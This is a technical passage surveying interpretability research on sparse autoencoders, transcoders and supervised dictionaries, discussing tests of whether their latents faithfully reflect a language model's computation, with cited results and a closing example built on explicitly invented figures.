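Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Real activations vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so a useful direction usually has a part that has no effect by itself. They regard this as a fact about how networks represent information, and one that a good method should be able to discover.

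They also argue that the test used in the bottom row of the table would reject (0, 0, 1), the direction that carries the input to the output in the toy network. The component of this direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and in their calculation, patching along it changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and they did not rescale the component. After rescaling, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction can affect the output in a network with a single output. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works.

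They object that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. A percentage reduction in preference can also exaggerate an effect, since a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. That's a fair warning, but GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% reduction in preference would bring typical odds of that size down to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three such contributions together would reverse the answer.

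Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against a second experiment, on factual recall, where the search fitted a separate direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only insert the desired answer, and nobody tested it on other facts.

Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is about what an explanation is for. If it only has to predict and control the output, a direction that does so is enough. If it has to describe how the model normally works, the MLP direction fails, and the experiments on both sides support this. Wu and colleagues also traced most of the information about name position to the attention heads in the same layer and found almost none in the MLP. As with HI-Concept's flip rates, a strong effect on the output is weak evidence of a real pathway when training optimized for that effect.

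### A testbed where transcoders did better

Training a dictionary on what the model computes can still help. In *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), the dictionaries trained on a computation recovered the true mechanism better than those trained on reconstruction.

In one five-layer language model built for children's stories, each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute for each token. Each MLP output is therefore a sum of eight known directions. The neurons are much easier to interpret than usual. When a language model used descriptions of them to predict whether they would activate on new text, it was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

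Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. The SAE took the MLP's output and reconstructed it, while the transcoder predicted that output from the MLP's input. For every true neuron, the researchers found the most similar direction in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random directions would score roughly 0.24 in a space of this size.

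The transcoder also had the lower error, 0.01 of the output's variance against 0.038 for the SAE, even though the SAE seemed to have the easier task. The SAE received its target as input, and a perfect solution was available to it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can reach a low error with directions that are merely convenient, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour across many inputs.

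The transcoder also outperformed the SAE in every test with 4 and 16 active latents and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions, using three seeds each. It scored between 0.559 and 0.720, while the SAE never exceeded 0.469. These tests were meant to check whether the transcoder did well because it had the same form as the MLP, but every transcoder was still a single sparse layer, which gave it an advantage it might not have in an ordinary model.

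This is good evidence that learning a function can reveal more about it than reconstructing its outputs. It also fits the finding that transcoders for ordinary models copy many individual neurons. The testbed was built so that copying neurons is the right answer, but it might not be in a model whose neurons each serve several features.

The result offers less support for training on the final output, because these transcoders had to match the true state after one step, and an end-to-end loss drops that requirement. A few memorising latents among thousands would also barely change the average similarity. Training SAEs on the same model's final output, with and without the downstream term, would directly test whether an output loss brings a dictionary closer to the known neurons or further away.

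## Tests for whether a supervised dictionary is faithful

Researchers have no list of an ordinary language model's true features to compare a dictionary with, so they rely on indirect tests. Most of these tests favour dictionaries whose training loss resembles what the test measures. A supervised dictionary therefore has to pass several tests, including some that measure something very different from its training loss.

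### Output agreement and a certificate for it

Output agreement measures how closely the model's outputs match the originals when the dictionary's reconstructions replace its activations, usually by KL divergence or the increase in cross-entropy. This test favours dictionaries trained end-to-end, because their training optimises agreement directly, and it can't detect when the same outputs are produced through a different mechanism. It is still a good first test for a dictionary trained on labels, because a label loss doesn't guarantee that the model's outputs are preserved.

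A measurement on some text also leaves open how the dictionary would do on other text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal address this with a certificate, which is an upper limit on the original model's average loss, computed by way of the dictionary. They first run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens and record every latent that activates. This set is the pool. On new text, they then measure three quantities:

- The proxy risk $\hat R$ is the model's loss when it runs on reconstructions that use only latents from the pool.
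- The reconstruction loss gap $\hat\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference between the original model's loss on a text and its loss with the unrestricted reconstruction inserted.
- The support mismatch $\hat\eta$ is the share of texts that need a latent from outside the pool.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the original model's average loss $R(M)$ on text of the same kind satisfies

$$R(M) \le \hat R + \hat\epsilon + \Delta\,\hat\eta + \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2N}}\Big(2\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{3}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\ln\tfrac{6}{\delta}}\Big)$$

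where $N$ is the number of test texts and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses. The original loss can exceed the loss with the SAE inserted by at most the gap. Restricting the SAE to the pool matters only on texts that need a missing latent, and there it changes the loss by at most $\Delta$. The last term allows for the limited sample. To keep $\Delta$ finite, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix every prediction half and half with a uniform guess.

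For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 texts of 32 tokens, the proxy risk is 6.21 bits, the gap 0.92, the mismatch term 0.05 and the sampling term 0.75. These add up to a certificate of about 7.9 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss from guessing uniformly, which is 17.0 bits here.

They obtained non-vacuous certificates for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. Even a stricter version, which has to hold for every possible pool of the same size, needed only 2,000 to 5,000 texts. In Llama, SAEs at layers 20 to 30 passed, but those at layers 4 to 16 could not have passed with any amount of test data. The pool also has to be large enough. When it was built from only 0.28 million tokens, 24.7% of the test texts needed a latent that was missing from the pool, and the layer-30 certificate rose to 12.1 bits.

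The certificate is more useful for locating what went wrong than as a pass-or-fail test, because an SAE can pass and still change the model's predictions substantially. The layer-20 SAE passed, but with it inserted, the model's top choice of next token matched the original's only 36% of the time, and the KL divergence was 3.9 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also point out that one can bound the original model's loss more tightly without the SAE (5.5 bits in the layer-30 example).

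The certificate doesn't penalise a dictionary for correcting the model. This is a particular problem for supervised dictionaries, because training on true labels rewards such corrections. Suppose the original model has a loss of 5.0 on every text. A dictionary that raises the loss to 5.3 has a proxy risk of 5.3 and a gap of 0.3, for a total of 5.6. A dictionary that lowers it to 4.7 also has a gap of 0.3, but its total is 5.0, the same as a perfect dictionary's. The gap also compares averages over whole texts, so a better prediction on one token can offset a worse one on another.

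The guarantee assumes that the test texts are independent random samples from one source, here English web text, and that the SAE and pool were fixed before anyone looked at those texts. It does not cover a new task, and it does not directly cover a dictionary that someone picked from many because it had the best certificate on the same texts.

### Error at later layers

Comparing activations at later layers can expose a substitute mechanism that produces the right output. This test favours SAEs trained with the downstream term, because that term penalises the same error. It misses cases where the activations are right but the latents divide them up wrongly.

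The error at a later layer depends on both the error the dictionary introduces and how the layers in between change it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal separated the two by comparing the original and altered runs after each later layer. In Llama-3-8B, errors from SAEs at layers 4 and 8 grew severely within one or two layers, while those from layers 24 to 30 started small and barely grew. In GPT-2 small, the choice of layer made much less difference to the certificates. Dictionaries are therefore best compared at the same layer. Most dictionaries in the ClassifSAE experiments are close to the output, so there are few later layers in which to look for errors.

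### Removing a latent

Ablation measures functional relevance, but the result depends on which tokens are averaged. Suppose one latent is active on one token in 1,000, and removing it there changes the output by a KL divergence of 0.5. Another is active on every token and has an effect of 0.01. The second latent looks 20 times as important as the first when effects are averaged over all tokens, but the first looks 50 times as important when each latent's effect is averaged only over the tokens where it is active.

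Averaging over all inputs measures how much of the model's ordinary behaviour a latent accounts for, but rare features have little effect on this average. Averaging only over inputs where the latent is active can detect rare features, but it omits inputs where the latent should have been active and was not, as in absorption. Both averages favour dictionaries trained on the output or on the effects of removal, and neither establishes that the original model uses the latent's direction.

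Removing any active latent has some effect, so the test needs a control. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) chose latents whose directions raise the logits of a coherent group of tokens, such as "trusted" and "distrust". They removed each one on the text that activated it most and compared the effect with that of removing another latent of matched norm, active at the same position. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect on the logit was 0.8 to 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the control. The design favours the chosen latents because it measures the effect only on the token that their own weights point to.

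*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends further controls, including changes of the same size in other directions, naturally occurring replacement values, and measurements of unintended effects. It adds that even a well-controlled effect supports only a claim about the intervention, and that explaining the unmodified computation takes more evidence.

These controls matter more with a label loss, because a latent that predicts a behaviour may not cause it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used two methods to predict whether removing a latent would raise or lower a model's output score. Among removals that had any effect, predictions from the output's gradient were right 91–97% of the time. Predictions from the weights of a linear probe, which reflect how the latent's activity varies with the behaviour,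 were right only 17–35% of the time.

### Predicting wrong answers and causing them

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, an audit of multiple-choice answering, shows the difference between prediction and causation most clearly. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) studied published SAEs for Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight datasets and used labels only to choose latents. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, and varied the prompt format and the order of the answers.

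Latents at the prompt's last token predicted, with an AUC of about 0.72, whether the answer would be wrong. They predicted related targets, such as a low margin, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74. Many could do this by tracking something incidental, such as the answer's letter, the prompt format or the topic. Nourbakhsh and colleagues discarded the latents most strongly related to any of these, then kept those whose directions pointed towards or against the correct answer. This left 55 latents that one could find without knowing the correct answer.

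They set each of these latents to zero, set it to its average, or increased it by one of three amounts, on the test questions where it was most active. As controls, they used randomly chosen latents that were also active on test questions.

| Where they changed the latent | Average size of margin change | Same, for controls | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
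| Last token of the prompt | 0.154 | 0.237 | 2 of 2,500 trials | 9 |
| Question | 0.158 | 0.135 | 16 of 21,110 trials | 17 |
| Answer options | 0.216 | 0.159 | 19 of 20,170 trials | 19 |

At the question and option positions combined, changing the chosen latents moved the margin more than changing the controls did. It also corrected 0.19% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for the controls. These differences are statistically clear, so the latents have some causal influence. But across all three positions, changing the latents corrected 37 answers and made 45 correct answers wrong. At the last token, where the latents had predicted errors, the controls had the larger effect. The direction of the latents' effects was no more consistent across prompt formats and answer orders than that of the controls' effects.

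The audit also tested an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting false answers with SAE latents. Its latents predicted errors with an AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for random sets of latents. The HalluSAE latents moved the margin by 1.76 on average, far more than the other latents, but did not correct significantly more answers. About 95% of them failed the check for incidental cues, and they were active far more often than the comparison latents.

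All the interventions changed one latent at a time in small models, so groups of latents might still cause errors together. But a dictionary trained on right-or-wrong labels could use the same incidental cues, and doing so would lower its loss.

### Agreement between seeds

Training the same dictionary from several random seeds tests whether the objective and data determine its latents. In GPT-2 small, latents were much more consistent across seeds with reconstruction-only training or the downstream term than with the pure output loss. Label training has an unfair advantage on this test, because a latent reserved for "plural subject" will respond to plural subjects whatever the seed. For supervised dictionaries, researchers should therefore compare the latents' directions and effects as well as their labels.

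*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matches latents between image-model SAEs trained from different seeds, then checks whether the effect of removing a latent carries over to its match. Of 512 matched pairs, 54 passed in one setting, 230 in another and 356 in a third. None of 4,608 randomly permuted pairs passed, so matching does better than chance, but even pairs with closely matched directions often failed. Agreement between seeds is evidence only that training is reproducible, since every seed could learn the same shortcut.

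### Other tasks and other text

A supervised dictionary should also work on tasks and text that its training loss did not cover. This test favours dictionaries trained on broad text over those trained for one task. A faithful dictionary can still fail it, because the model may use a feature on one task but not on another.

Researchers often use SAEBench to test whether a dictionary is faithful, but some of its scores are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran the benchmark's tests with new random seeds, tracked scores during training, and built versions of the tests for synthetic data with known features. TPP and SCR, which remove the latents linked to a concept, did badly. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on. On synthetic data, with both tests at their standard settings, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below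 11 of 35 trained ones, and TPP scores had almost no correlation with how well the SAE's directions matched the true features.

The lower SCR and TPP scores Karvonen found for SAEs trained with an output loss throughout are therefore weak evidence against those SAEs. A version of the concept-detection test with 113 datasets was the most reliable, but even it struggled to separate similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, the best-scoring variant on many of the other scores was different for each of the three training seeds.

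### Dictionaries with random parts

A good score is weak evidence that a dictionary is faithful if a dictionary that could not have learned the model's features scores almost as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests for this with three baselines. The first freezes the dictionary directions at random values and trains the rest. The second freezes the encoder's weights and trains only the thresholds and the dictionary directions. The third lets the directions move but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

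The paper first shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee faithful features. It builds synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the features, while a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, the TopK SAE found 43% of them, and all the SAEs found mainly the most common ones.

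The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 500 million training tokens for each dictionary. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents per token:

| | Fully trained | Partly frozen directions | Frozen directions | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Concept detection, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
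| Concept detection, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Readability measures how well a description of a latent predicts which texts activate it. The partly frozen dictionary scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5. TopK's success on synthetic data did not carry over to real activations, because its frozen versions were also competitive there.

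The paper overstates its results when it describes its baselines as matching trained SAEs. No single baseline came close on every measure. Across the paper's models, layers and architectures, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at detecting concepts with a single latent in 21 of the 30, and at editing in 20.

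"Partly frozen" directions can also change more than the term suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the required similarity to 0.95 lowers the maximum from 0.6 to 0.31. In the paper's test of this stricter limit, the variance explained fell to 0.69, while editing fell only to 0.68.

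The readability result is simpler to explain because the score depends only on when a latent activates. The encoder determines this, and the partly frozen dictionary's encoder was fully trained. A readable latent may therefore have a dictionary direction that is mostly random. The dictionary with a frozen encoder is the stricter baseline for readability, and about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Readability and variance explained can support the claim that a dictionary has found the model's features only if it clearly beats a suitable baseline.

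The baseline for a supervised dictionary should be trained with the same added label loss. If the classifier takes the code as input, as in ClassifSAE and AlignSAE, the label loss doesn't depend on the decoder directions, so freezing them is not enough. One would also have to freeze the encoder, or judge the dictionary by inserting its reconstructions into the model.

Having more influential latents is not a sign of a better dictionary, because randomizing part of a dictionary can increase their number. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counts the latents whose estimated effect on the output exceeds a fixed threshold. A trained SAE had 328. With random directions the count fell to 225, but with a random encoder it rose to 3,040 because nearly all the latents became active.

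### Control labels

Training on random labels tests how much of a supervised dictionary's success comes from its ability to fit any labels. The simplest version is to shuffle the labels between examples, as Stępień and colleagues did for ClasSAE. Accuracy on new examples should then fall to chance, and theirs did. This rules out a leak in the evaluation but little else, because shuffled labels contain nothing that could carry over to new examples.

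A harder control, which researchers have used with linear probes, gives each word a fixed random label, so "dog" might always be in class 1 and "river" in class 2. A dictionary can learn these labels because activations encode the word. If it reaches 90% accuracy on them and 95% on the real labels, most of its success may come from memorising words. If it reaches only 60% on the random labels, the real labels must correspond to something in the activations that is easier to find.

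Control labels can also serve as a baseline for ablation. A latent trained on a random class of words gets the same supervision as one trained on a real concept, but there is no reason to expect the model to use that class. If removing either latent has a similar effect, supervision explains the effect at least as well as the concept does.

These tests favour objectives that use few or no labels, because those objectives have less opportunity to fit arbitrary labels. The tests also fail to flag concepts that are easy to detect but that the model doesn't use.

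### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Labels can also help evaluate dictionaries trained without them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had traced the circuit. They describe each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary in the earlier example about a trip to the shop), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

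Their supervised dictionary has one direction for each value of each attribute, and they get it by averaging rather than by training on a loss:

$$u_{i=v} = \big(\text{mean activation when attribute } i \text{ has value } v\big) - \bar a, \qquad \hat a = \bar a + u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the mean activation over all prompts. To edit an attribute, they subtract the direction for its old value and add the one for its new value. If the directions for the two name orders are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), swapping the order changes an activation of (3.2, 1.4) to (−0.8, 1.4).

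This method has a built-in control for irrelevant labels, because with enough data, the directions for an attribute that a linear probe could not detect shrink to zero. The averages also don't use the model's output, so successful edits are independent evidence that the directions matter.

Makelov and colleagues compared this dictionary with SAEs in three ways. They first tested whether the reconstructions were sufficient for the task, and whether removing them hurt performance as much as replacing the activation with its mean. Next, they edited attributes by changing as few latents as possible and compared the result with that of inserting the real activation from a prompt that had the new value. Finally, they checked whether latents matched the attributes, or combinations of them, and affected the output accordingly.

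The supervised dictionary reconstructed the activations well with three active directions. Its edits gave the same prediction as inserting the real activation more than 80% of the time, although for the repeated name, making no change often did nearly as well. SAEs trained only on prompts for this task did worse, but changing two to six of their latents could still edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes, which sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction.

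As a baseline, Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task with their directions frozen at random values. These did much worse at editing than ordinary task-trained SAEs, so the test can distinguish learned directions from random ones. But they did about as well as SAEs trained on web text, which suggests that the web-text SAEs had learned little that was useful for controlling this task.

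The yardstick also revealed two problems with the SAEs. Although both names affected the output of one attention head about equally, the SAEs found many latents for the indirect object but few for the repeated name, whose directions were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues weakened the indirect object's directions in the activations, the SAEs found more latents for the repeated name. The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning.

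The comparison covers one task in one small model, and the SAEs were not carefully tuned. It also depends on choosing the right attributes. Makelov and colleagues could do this because they already knew the circuit, but people usually want a dictionary because they don't know the circuit. Still, the experiment shows that a dictionary built from labels can be faithful to a model's computation when the labels match the variables the model uses.

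### Three dictionaries compared

The following example uses invented figures. Three dictionaries each have a latent trained to detect plural subjects. Detecting them should help the model choose "are" over "is". All three dictionaries have the same L0 of 30, because sparser dictionaries tend to have more influential latents regardless of their loss. The ablation rows count only sentences where the latent is active.

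| Invented figures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at detecting plural subjects | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Accuracy of the same method on random word labels | 60% | 90% | 62% |
| KL divergence of the output | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Error at the next layer, as a share of the variance | 6% | 7% | 40% |
| Verb changes when the latent is removed | 45% | 3% | 60% |
| Verb changes when a control latent is removed | 3% | 3% | 4% |
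| Cosine similarity of the latent's direction between seeds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Verb changes on removal, in new kinds of sentence | 40% | 3% | 9% |

Someone who looked only at detection would choose B, and someone who looked only at the output or at ablation on familiar sentences would choose C.

A's results suggest that the latent is a real feature. Removing it changes the verb far more often than removing a control does, the effect also occurs in new sentences, and the later activations stay close to the originals.

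B's latent looks like a label detector. It is the most accurate and its direction is stable, but removing it has no more effect than removing a control. The method's high accuracy on random labels suggests that it could have fitted almost any label.

C has probably learned a substitute mechanism. It preserves the output best, but the next layer receives something quite different from the original activation. Training with another seed produces a different direction, and most of the latent's effect disappears on new sentences.

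B's pattern may also arise because several latents carry the same real feature, so that when one is removed, the others still supply it. Removing all the latents related to plural subjects at once would distinguish this explanation from the first. If the verb then changed in 45% of sentences, compared with 3% after removing an equally large group of control latents, the feature would be real but spread over several latents.

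A's pattern is not proof either, because every seed might find the same shortcut, as could happen with the lookup table in the cross-layer transcoder. Checking this requires sentences on which the suspected shortcut and the proposed feature predict different verbs. In "The key to the cabinets", a latent that tracks whether the subject is plural should be inactive where the model chooses the verb, while one that tracks whether the nearest noun is plural should be active.
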